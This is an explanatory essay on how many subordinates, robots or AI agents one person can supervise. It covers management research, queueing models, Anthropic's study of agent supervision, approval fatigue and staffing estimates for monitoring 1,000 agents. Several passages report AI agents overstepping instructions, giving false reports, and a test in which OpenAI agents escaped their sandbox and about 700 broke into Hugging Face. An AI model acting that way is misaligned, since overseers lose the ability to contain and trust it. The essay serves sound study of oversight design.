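The British general Sir Ian Hamilton gave the best-known early figure in 1921. As Graicunas quotes him in the volume by Gulick and colleagues, Hamilton thought the average brain could handle three to six other brains. He said that two deputies wouldn't give a chief enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give him a ten-hour day. He mentions a politician in charge of munitions who had 17 people reporting to him and nearly died of overwork. Hamilton favoured groups of three near the top of an organisation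 and six near the bottom, reasoning that a chief can take on more subordinates if each has less responsibility.

Some businessmen agreed. In the early 1920s the president of General Electric thought his eight or nine direct reports were too many and planned to cut the number to four or five. Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, later put the limit at five or six subordinates whose work interlocks. Nickols notes that Graicunas and Urwick both cited Hamilton, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it looks.

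Besides his formula for counting relations, Graicunas appealed to psychology. Most people can repeat no more than about six digits after hearing them once, and he took this as a sign that a manager can't attend to many more than six subordinates. But a manager can deal with subordinates one at a time, as a doctor does with patients, and so doesn't have to keep all of them in mind at once.

### Few subordinates or few layers

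In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon (1946) compared administrative principles to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. The rule that managers should have few subordinates conflicts with the equally plausible rule that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before somebody acts on it.

Simon presented two reports in which an adviser recommends opposite changes to a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees answer to the health officer, who is swamped with details such as clinic treatments, so the adviser recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, the department already has those supervisors, but approvals take too long and four of its best-trained people spend most of their time on administration, so the adviser recommends abolishing the two posts. Either report would probably persuade a reader who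 hadn't seen the other.

Narrow spans also slow down decisions between people in different teams. In an office of 64 clerks where every manager has four subordinates, a question between two clerks may have to go up three levels to reach a manager they share, and the answer has to come back down three. If every manager has eight subordinates, the question goes up at most two levels.

Simon accepted that an officer with too many subordinates loses control over them. His complaint was that advocates of narrow spans had proposed three, five and even eleven without explaining how they arrived at the number. (This was slightly unfair to Graicunas, who had at least offered a calculation.)

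### Counts of real teams

Real spans vary far more than Hamilton's rule allows. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) summarises the industrial sociologist Joan Woodward's study of more than 200 British firms. Some made things to individual order, such as ships, some mass-produced goods on assembly lines, and some ran continuous processes, such as making chemicals. Spans differed between these groups, but the successful firms within each group had similar spans, which suggests that the right number depends on the work.

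The average American manager supervised 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013, according to Gallup figures in *Span of Control: What's the Optimal Team Size for Managers?* (Harter, 2026). Nurse managers in Spain's public general hospitals supervise 27 nurses on average, according to *Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* (Boned-Galán, López-Ibort and Gascón-Catalán, 2023).

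| Managers | Subordinates | Typical span | Largest span |
|---|---|---|---|
| British chief executives | Senior managers | 6 (median) | 12 |
| First-line supervisors in British mass production | Factory workers | 50 (average) | 90 |
| Texas school administrators | Teachers | 13.8 (average) | 30.5 |
| Texas central-office administrators | School administrators | 2.4 (average) | 11.3 |
| Spanish nurse managers | Nurses | 27 (average) | 105 |
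| American managers, 2025 | All employees | 5 to 6 (median), 12.1 (average) | not given |

The American median has hardly changed, so most managers still have about as many subordinates as Hamilton recommended. But 13% of managers have 25 or more. That means they supervise at least a quarter of all the employees, and probably closer to half. Many employees therefore have a boss whose team is much larger than the median.

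The figures also depend on who counts as a subordinate. The Spanish average of 27 can double or triple when it includes assistants and technicians. The Texas figures are ratios of one group of staff to another, so they don't show how many teachers each administrator supervised. Meyer, O'Brien-Pallas and colleagues (2014) found that teamwork in hospitals didn't vary with a manager's span, but was worse when the manager had more areas to run or more staff who weren't direct reports. Someone who directs one lead agent with 50 subagents has a span of 1 or 51, depending on whether the subagents count.

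### Results under wide and narrow spans

In 2000 Meier and Bohte proposed that a medium span, or number of workers per manager, works best. Jacobsen, Hansen and Pedersen (2023) explain the reasoning in *Not too narrow, not too broad*. Narrowing spans replaces productive workers with managers, while widening them makes it harder for managers to direct and coordinate. The savings from widening also shrink quickly. Workers make up 83% of staff with five per manager, 91% with ten and 95% with 20.

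Meier and Bohte's later study covered 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997. After controlling for pupils' poverty and ethnicity, teachers' pay and experience, class size and spending, they found that each extra teacher per administrator was associated with test scores 0.11 points higher. That amounts to three points between the narrowest and widest spans, about the same as the difference they found for a 12-point gap in the percentage of poor pupils. They also tested Woodward's idea that the usual span for a type of organisation works best, and found that districts further from the usual span scored slightly higher.

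The study doesn't show that a district could raise its scores by dismissing administrators, because capable teachers may both need less supervision and get better results. Meier and Bohte also counted each year of a district's data as a separate observation. Since a district probably changes little from one year to the next, four years of data on one district provide less information than data on four separate districts, and the results are likely to be less certain than their statistics indicate.

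Smaller teams did better in studies of other workplaces. Gittell (2001), in *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, found that airline supervisors with smaller spans had better coordination among their staff and better performance. The narrow spans averaged nine people and the wide ones 34, according to Jankelová and Joniaková (2021), in *Communication Skills and Transformational Leadership Style of First-Line Nurse Managers*. A likely reason for the difference from schools is that people in several jobs must work together within minutes to get a plane away on time, whereas teachers spend most of the day alone with their classes.

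Jacobsen and colleagues surveyed 393 nursing managers and 1,699 nurses in Danish hospitals. Nurses whose managers had medium spans were the most satisfied and reported the most active leadership. Even within one workplace, the best span can depend on the goal. In another Danish study, reviewed by Boned-Galán and colleagues, hospital staff under managers with wide spans felt that nobody listened to them, but had more flexibility and more chances to develop.

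Boned-Galán and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of nurse managers, only three of which focused on patients. In one of those, units whose managers had excessive spans had four times as many medication errors and three times as many hospital-acquired infections, but no more falls. Results for staff were mixed. *How Span of Control Impacts Nurse Managers and Hospital Outcomes*, an article for hospital executives, reports that staff turnover rises 1.6% for every ten employees added to a manager's span, but some of the reviewed studies found no link with turnover.

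Some nursing studies don't measure span by headcount. One study that linked wide spans to medication errors and infections used a score developed at the Ottawa Hospital. According to *Exploring turnover among first-line managers in healthcare* (Svanström, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the score also accounts for staff turnover, absences, inexperienced staff and the risks a unit manages. A ward of new nurses would score higher than an equally large ward of experienced ones, and would probably make more medication errors under any manager.

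None of the 21 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated only three as quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers studied a deliberate change without assigning it at random. In one of the three, staff commitment improved after four units each got an extra manager. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between wards, but if the hospital chose units with poor morale, some might have improved without the extra manager. Hospitals may also give the largest teams to their best managers, which would make large teams look less harmful than they are.

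*Measuring the Impact of Reducing Principal Supervisors' Leadership Portfolios*, a study of large school districts, found that giving supervisors fewer principals to oversee had little effect on academic results, though the effect was somewhat larger in elementary schools than in secondary schools.

Svanström and colleagues followed 87 Swedish healthcare managers for 40 months, during which 28 left their posts. The number of employees they managed didn't predict who would leave, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The results are compatible with anything from a 37% lower risk of leaving to a 55% higher one for a manager with ten extra employees.

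### Conditions that allow wider spans

Luther Gulick thought a manager could supervise more people if they did similar work, if the organisation was stable, and if everyone worked in the same building. The Texas data mostly support the first two. Each administrator had fewer teachers where staff did a wider range of jobs, where pupils came from a wider mix of ethnic groups, and where more teachers left each year. Administrators had more teachers each where the teachers were experienced.

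Districts with a wider mix of classes, such as vocational and bilingual ones, also had more teachers per administrator. Meier and Bohte attribute this to specialist teachers dealing with the variety themselves and needing less supervision. They still end by recommending narrow spans where teaching is varied, which their figures don't support. All of these are spans that districts chose, which may not be the ones that worked best.

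A manager can also supervise more people if their jobs don't depend on each other. Graicunas made an exception for routine work for this reason, and Urwick's limit applied only to subordinates whose work interlocks. Mass production may have allowed spans of 50 because the tasks were similar and a supervisor could count the output, whereas a ward manager can't judge a nurse's shift by counting.

The time it takes to talk to staff can't be the main reason for a limit of six. Harter reports that managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week. He recommends a useful conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee every week. At 30 minutes each, 24 hours would be enough for 48 people. Much of a manager's remaining time presumably goes to meetings, coordination and solving problems, and the amount needed depends on the work. Other staff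 can take on some of these tasks. In one of the nursing studies, fewer nurse managers left hospitals that gave them more clerical and operational support.

### AI subagents in place of people

Suppose an accounting firm replaces 12 bookkeepers with 12 AI subagents under the same manager. Some of the manager's work disappears, because subagents don't need career advice or holidays. Fortune (2026) reports that coaching and mentoring suffer first when a boss has 12 people instead of six. If the manager used to talk to each bookkeeper for half an hour a week, the change saves six hours a week, though the manager will use some of that time to write and correct the subagents' instructions.

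The manager can also see more of what subagents did, even from a different location. A subagent's log shows each step it took, though not always the reason, whereas a human bookkeeper may not remember in June why she moved a payment in March. But the manager can't read any faster, so logs help more with investigating a known problem than with noticing a new one.

Because the subagents are copies of one model, an explanation of a tax rule that works for one will probably work for the other 11. Subagents also don't resign, whereas about 10% of Texas teachers left their district each year. But if the firm switches to a new model, it replaces the whole team at once, and what the manager learned about the old team's habits may no longer apply. Copies may also share a fault, such as misreading a rule in the same way. Twelve human bookkeepers seldom do that, and one might correct another's mistake.

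Delays do less harm when the manager can pause subagents. Hamilton's munitions chief kept 17 people waiting, but a waiting subagent draws no wages and doesn't get bored. The manager could leave a doubtful case until Monday if no tax return is due before then. But if the subagents depend on each other's work, pausing one may hold up the other 11.

Headcount is a poor measure of a manager's load when subagents work much faster than people. Suppose a manager supervises 12 subagents, and each does in an hour what a bookkeeper does in a day. In an eight-hour day they do the work of 96 bookkeepers, and if they also run through the night they do the work of 288. Their manager has up to 24 times as much work to check as a manager of 12 bookkeepers.

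Employees also have personal reasons to behave well. A bookkeeper who invents an invoice could lose her job and perhaps go to prison, and knowing this keeps most bookkeepers honest when nobody is looking. A subagent has no career to lose and no legal liability, so the firm and its manager bear the consequences. Developers train models to behave well, and this may work better than the threat of dismissal. But the number of people a manager can supervise depends partly on their fear of consequences, so it can't show how closely a manager needs to watch subagents.

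Firms have a much stronger financial reason to widen a manager's span for agents than for people. If a worker costs as much as a manager, going from 10 subordinates per manager to 100 cuts the total cost per worker by about 8%. If a subagent costs a hundredth as much as its manager, the same change cuts the total cost per subagent by about 82%. A firm may therefore keep adding subagents well after the manager can no longer check their work.

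Because subagents can be copied, the accounting firm could also run the randomised trial that the nursing research lacks. It could randomly assign its managers to oversee 5, 10 or 20 identical subagents, plant the same kinds of mistakes in the accounts, and count how many each manager catches. A hospital couldn't run this trial because nurses differ from one another and it wouldn't be allowed to plant medication errors.

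## How many robots or AI agents one person can supervise

Engineers who study robots measure a supervisor's load in minutes rather than by the number of robots, because a robot that stops at every ditch takes much more of a person's time than one that can cross a field by itself. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used this idea to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once without leaving any waiting.

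### Time alone and time for help

The calculation needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again, including the time to work out what it was doing. In the form that Jacob Crandall and co-authors used in 2005,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

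If a coding agent works for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of an engineer's attention, the engineer can give a minute each to 29 other agents while it works, so fan-out is 30. If the engineer needed five minutes to understand each question, fan-out would be under seven. Clearer questions can therefore raise fan-out even if the agents get no better at their work.

One person can supervise a mix of agents that need different amounts of help. Olsen and Goodrich calculated the share of a person's time that each robot takes by dividing its interaction time by the sum of its interaction time and the time it works alone. The agent described above takes a thirtieth of the engineer's time. An agent that works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of help takes half, so 15 of the first kind would take up the rest.

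Neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, whether or not the agent asks for help. If an agent misreads the tax rules after ten minutes and carries on until its next question at minute 29, its neglect time is ten minutes and its fan-out is 11. A company can easily get the time between questions from a log, but using it as neglect time will overestimate fan-out for agents that don't notice their own mistakes.

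### Why 30 agents are too many

One engineer could serve 30 agents without delay only if they asked for help in perfect rotation and the engineer never took a break. Real requests bunch together. In the simplest model of a queue, each agent asks at random, once every 30 minutes on average, and answers vary in length but average one minute. The average wait in minutes is then

share of time the engineer is busy ÷ share of time the engineer is free

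With 20 agents, the engineer is busy about 67% of the time and the average wait is 2 minutes. With 28 agents, those figures rise to about 93% and 14 minutes. With 30, the queue grows without limit.

In this model, agents keep asking questions at the same rate while they wait for answers. But a stuck agent usually asks once and stops, so new requests slow down as the queue gets longer. The last two columns below account for this slowdown.

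| Agents | Average wait if agents keep asking | Average wait if waiting agents stop | Agents at work if waiting agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 9.5 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 18.5 |
| 28 | 14 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 24.5 |
| 30 | no limit | 3.9 minutes | 25.7 |
| 40 | no limit | 10.4 minutes | 28.7 |
| 60 | no limit | 30 minutes | 29.0 |

The engineer answers at most one request a minute, and each answer leads to 29 minutes of work, so no more than 29 agents can be working on average. Going from 40 agents to 60 adds about a third of one agent's work. The system keeps running, but the engineer is busy all day and many of the agents are idle, which a company may take as a sign that the engineer should answer faster.

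### Operators of missiles and drones

People seem to get worse at supervising before they run out of time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated in-flight missiles to urgent targets, with each person handling 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

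They suggested that performance falls off once an operator is busy for more than about 70% of the time. For our engineer, that would mean 21 agents instead of 30. But the threshold comes from people choosing targets under time pressure, and it may be different for someone reviewing code.

In 2008 Cummings and another co-author examined the waiting times that the fan-out formula had left out. A vehicle may wait while the operator reads up on its situation or helps other vehicles, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft, counting these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the biggest cause. When the aircraft acted on their own plans unless the operator objected, there was much less queuing, but the prediction still fell by 36%.

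They corrected the formula by adding the waits to interaction time. If our engineer takes two minutes on average to notice that an agent has stopped, fan-out drops from 30 to about 11 (29 ÷ 3 + 1). An alert from the agent could remove most of that delay, but only if the agent detects that something is wrong.

### A hundred robots and 3,000 taxis

In 2021 one commander directed a far larger group, a swarm of more than 100 ground and flying robots, in the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The exercise took place at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker (2023) estimated the commander's workload in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

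The commander chose a tactic, such as keeping watch on a building, and left software to pick the robots and plan their routes. A swarm can also keep working after losing a few robots, so the commander can ignore many single failures, whereas an insurer can't ignore a few wrongly refused claims. The commander belonged to one of the teams that had developed the swarm's software, so a newcomer might not have managed as well.

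Robotaxis have an even higher ratio of machines to people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per staff member, but the cars aren't all on the road at once. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If moving cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 of them are moving at any moment, or 17 per staff member.

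These staff also do less than full supervision. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* summarises a letter from the company to US Senator Edward Markey. The staff give advice when a car's software flags uncertainty, rather than watching the cars' cameras. The software can override their advice, and the car usually resolves the problem before anyone replies. This saves a great deal of human time, but as with any management by exception, the staff aren't alerted to mistakes the software makes without flagging uncertainty.

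Outsiders can't tell from the ratio how much help Waymo's cars need. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles how often people intervene, and none disclosed it (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo gives about 2,400 rides an hour. If each request took a minute and the 70 staff were busy 70% of the time, they could answer more than one request per ride. The same staff would also be enough if only one ride in a hundred needed help, but most of them would then have little to do.

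Waymo's staff also benefit from sharing the work. If ten engineers each looked after their own 28 agents, and the agents kept making requests, the average wait would be 14 minutes. It would be 1.2 minutes if all 280 agents shared one queue and the next free engineer took the next request.

Sharing works well when any member of staff can answer any request. For example, someone who has never seen a particular car can look at its cameras and judge whether a lane is closed. But an engineer who picks up an unfamiliar, half-finished program has to learn what it is for. If that adds one minute to each answer, the 280 agents need at least 19 engineers.

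### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In October 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own employees, who supervise AI agents every day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents in employees' interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter article on the study.

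Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. If we count the time agents get help as waiting, one engineer in our example would need 145 agents to reach that figure, because each agent works for 29 minutes and then needs only one minute of help. If agents instead work for five minutes and then need five minutes of help, one engineer would reach it with five agents. Quite small groups of agents may therefore overload an employee.

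The users may also not be overloaded. An agent can wait because its user is reading its answer, is in a meeting, or no longer needs it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. If an agent costs almost nothing while it waits, a sensible employee might start several and go back only to the most promising.

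The ratio of six to one also depends on definitions. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted the hours:

- Agents' hours include the time they spend generating text and using tools, and leave out waits of over 30 minutes. If shorter waits count as work, and 80% of the recorded hours were such waits, six hours of agent time would contain only 1.2 hours of work.
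- The researchers added in the hours of subagents, so an employee who starts ten subagents can log ten agent hours in one hour.
- They assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. If employees really work 60, the ratio is four to one.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Non-technical staff would need about half the working week. Hochstein lists 12 hours a week for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word an agent writes, but an engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output, so engineers have to rely on something else to select what they read.

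Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, such as one agent that sorts the requests of others. The share of interactive sessions spent on this kind of work rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. An automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so their accuracy depends on the summaries and the classifier. The figures count sessions, which can last a minute or a whole afternoon, so they don't show how much time employees spend managing agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, incorrectly describes the 22% as a share of employees' time.

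Sorting requests by urgency could help a lot. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as if someone were bleeding. In the earlier example of an engineer with 28 agents, requests wait 14 minutes on average. If a tenth of requests are urgent and the engineer always takes those first, the urgent ones wait about one minute and the others about 15. If every agent marks its request as urgent, the average wait for all of them is 14 minutes again.

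Anthropic has an interest in how the results look. Bot Mutiny quotes Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, who objected that the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares (Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time) and that no outside auditor had checked it. Park adds that Anthropic didn't publish the raw data, so nobody else can reproduce the results. These are good reasons to be careful with the productivity claims. Self-interest is a less obvious explanation for the 80% figure, since customers who learn that agents are mostly idle have less reason to pay for more of them.

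Bot Mutiny quotes another critic who found it strange to call human attention a "bottleneck". The word suggests that the person is a delay to get rid of, but removing the ten minutes someone spends checking a change to the payment system would also remove the check.

The researchers compared code by the same person from the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that employees deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by hand. But people reverse only the faults they notice, so if nobody reads most of the code, a hidden flaw can stay in it for a long time without affecting this comparison.

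### Approving without reading

An overseer who can't keep up with requests can approve them faster. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and people who have to click "approve" all day may stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this "approval fatigue" as one of several ways that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

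Users can fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them because harmful ones are rare. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every ten working days. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time, and each harmless request makes reading the next one seem less worthwhile.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. The overseer often also wants the task finished, which gives them a reason not to check too closely. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time in some scenarios when the automation was wrong, although they had the information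 to catch the mistake.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, though a high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. In another Anthropic study from early 2026, new users let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which can work well for mistakes they can see.

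Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training agents on users' approvals might reward plans that discourage scrutiny, because a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than a detailed one. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. A developer could test for it by comparing how well reviewers catch planted errors in the plans of older and newer models.

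### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. The operators had to take over only when something unusual went wrong, which is when the work is hardest, and they had lost the practice they used to get from running the plant by hand. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour without missing some.

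Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on their overseers. Some of their evidence for this is weak, such as people's own accounts of losing focus and a study that found less connected brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that engineers in an earlier survey of 132 at Anthropic had similar fears of losing skill, but those fears don't show that they lost any.

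Better evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The patients weren't assigned at random, and something else may have changed at the clinics, but Bainbridge would have predicted this sort of decline.

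People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein asks where senior engineers will come from if the industry stops training junior ones.

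Overseers can safely lose a skill once the machine is reliable enough that nobody needs to check that part of its work. Few programmers today could write the machine code their compilers produce, and this does little harm because compilers so rarely get it wrong. The mistakes and false reports of today's coding agents suggest that they aren't yet reliable enough for programmers to lose the skill of programming.

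Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas with an agent people have to authorise actions partway through a plan they must keep in their heads. They recommend that overseers regularly do some of the work without AI. The World Economic Forum's article recommends the same, comparing overseers to pilots, who have to practise flying without the autopilot. A firm that does this pays people to do slowly what an agent could do quickly, and may be tempted to stop when it gets busy.

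### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations treat human attention as scarce, decide in advance what an agent may do without asking, use software to check anything that needs no judgement, and have people review related actions together.

Sandboxing and automated approval both reduce the number of permission requests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. In March 2026 it introduced a classifier that approves actions that look safe and blocks the rest. In a test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

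Whether a filter like this improves oversight depends on how well people do without it. If 50 subagents each make 40 requests a day, one engineer working eight hours has 14 seconds for each of the 2,000 requests. With a filter that settles 95% of them, the engineer has nearly five minutes for each of the other 100. If the filter sends the engineer 83% of the dangerous requests, and the engineer recognises 90% of those, together they stop about 75%. The filter is then an improvement unless the engineer could have caught more than 75% at 14 seconds each, which seems unlikely for anything complicated.

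Reviewing actions in batches lets an engineer see whether 30 related changes fit together, which isn't possible when they arrive one at a time. But a single "approve" button for all 30 makes it easier to miss one that deletes a backup. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend requiring a separate check before an agent takes any step with serious consequences.

They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to check whether the overseer is still paying attention. Ten planted errors a week would be enough to detect a large decline. An engineer who catches 90% of them will miss three or more in only 7% of weeks, while one whose rate has fallen to 60% will do so in 83% of weeks. A manager could respond to a bad week by giving the engineer a rest or different work. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags,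 which also gives the staff something to find when there are no real weapons.

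## Estimating the oversight needed for a thousand agents

In November 2026 Anthropic described a group of 1,000 agents that worked for more than a day without a researcher directing them. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A computer checked every step. Martin reports that the work took 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a smaller group that had needed 11 days and 13 million lines of code to prove the same theorem two months earlier. The larger group's proof was a seventh as long.

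People had done a good deal of the directing in advance. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents sharing one machine had used up its memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them, so it gave each agent its own machine for the run with 1,000. During that run, the lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

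### Why so little human attention was enough

Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway to the language model, the shared code and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit beforehand, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards. When an agent submitted a proof, a grader checked it with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument.

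The agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, which would take one person around 50 working years to read. Nobody had to read them, because Lean checked the proof. To trust the result, a person needs to confirm only that the one-line final statement is Fermat's theorem and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A wrong definition of an advanced concept partway through couldn't make the theorem false, because the final statement is only about whole numbers.

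The sandboxes limited what could go wrong while the agents worked. Agents could not lose customers' money or send emails. They could waste computing time, overwrite each other's notes or block the shared code, but Anthropic could tolerate these problems.

Few tasks have both a result that a machine can check and actions that stay in a box:

| | Actions stay in a sandbox | Actions reach the outside world |
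|---|---|---|
| A machine can check the result | Proving a theorem | Speeding up a live database, where a slip could delete orders |
| Someone has to judge the result | Drafting a market report | Handling customers' accounts |

If agents work in a less isolated environment, even a valid mathematical proof can leave open whether they found it themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the company said it couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to an answer. OpenAI denies that the researcher's work influenced its model. A proof checker can't settle that dispute, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

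Sandboxes can also fail to contain agents. Davenport describes a test of 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately inside a closed exercise. They found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Martin therefore treats the sandbox as one layer among several.

### A thousand agents without a proof checker

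Suppose an electricity supplier has 1,000 agents that handle customer accounts. They change tariffs, issue credits, send letters, book visits and disconnect homes whose owners have moved out. No program can check whether a letter was fair or a disconnection was right. The figures below are invented, so a company would need to replace them with its own.

1. Each agent takes 60 actions an hour, so together they take 60,000.
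2. An automatic check flags 0.5% of the actions, or 300 an hour.
3. A second, slower check looks at those 300 and passes on 10% of them, so 30 cases an hour reach people.
4. A person can judge 12 cases an hour. Keeping people busy for no more than 80% of their time means 9.6 cases an hour each, and 30 ÷ 9.6 is 3.1, so the supplier needs four people on duty.

Three people could in theory judge 36 cases an hour, but in the simple queue model used for engineers and their agents, a case would wait seven minutes on average. With four people, it would wait about one minute. If the agents work around the clock, keeping four people on duty takes 17 employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

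If one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, such as disconnecting a home where somebody still lives, the agents take 0.6 seriously harmful actions an hour, or about 14 a day. If each automatic check catches 90% of the harmful actions that reach it, 81% of them reach a person. About one in 60 of the cases people judge is then harmful, and each person sees about one harmful case per eight-hour shift. The other 19% get past the checks, which is one harmful action every nine hours. If people also miss a tenth of the harmful cases they judge, one harmful action gets through every six hours in total.

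Some of these assumptions affect how many people the supplier needs, and others affect how much harm gets through:

| Change to the example | Cases an hour | People on duty | One harmful action gets past the automatic checks every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4 | 9 hours |
| First check flags 2% of actions | 120 | 13 | 9 hours |
| Each case takes 20 minutes to judge | 30 | 13 | 9 hours |
| Each agent takes 600 actions an hour | 300 | 32 | 53 minutes |
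| One action in 10,000 is harmful | 30 | 4 | 53 minutes |
| Each check catches only 70% | 30 | 4 | 3 hours |
| Both checks are blind to 30% of harmful actions | 30 | 4 | 4 hours |

Nearly all the cases that people judge are false alarms, so the number of staff needed depends almost entirely on how many false alarms there are and how long each takes. The harm, however, depends on what the checks miss. Four people could therefore keep up comfortably with their queue whether the supplier wrongly disconnects someone every nine hours or every hour, because their workload would be much the same.

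The last row of the table shows the case of correlated misses, which are likely if the checks run on the same model as the agents. Whether the two checks share misses with each other matters less here. An action reaches a person only if both checks flag it, so if they missed exactly the same 10%, fewer harmful actions would get through (one every 17 hours).

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Telukunta and colleagues, who proposed the inequality with human variety and "gain", suggest that companies estimate how many further failures each failure causes on average. If each harmful action that gets past the checks causes an average of 0.5 more, the supplier ends up with two in total, counting the original. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at one or more the number keeps growing until something stops it.

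The example leaves out harm that arises only from many actions together, such as when an agent gives one customer 40 small credits in a month. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating the agents should also request a review when it detects an unusual pattern across the group or costs that keep building up. Those reviews would add to the 30 cases an hour.

### When the harm comes first

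The calculation so far assumes that catching a harmful action prevents the harm. With four people on duty, a case takes about six minutes from flag to decision, with one minute of waiting and five of judging. An agent takes one action a minute, and a disconnection needs only one action, so the agent can complete it before anyone reaches a decision.

If half of all harmful actions do their damage at once, catching them six minutes later does not prevent the harm. Those actions and the ones that the checks miss would together harm a customer about every three hours instead of every nine.

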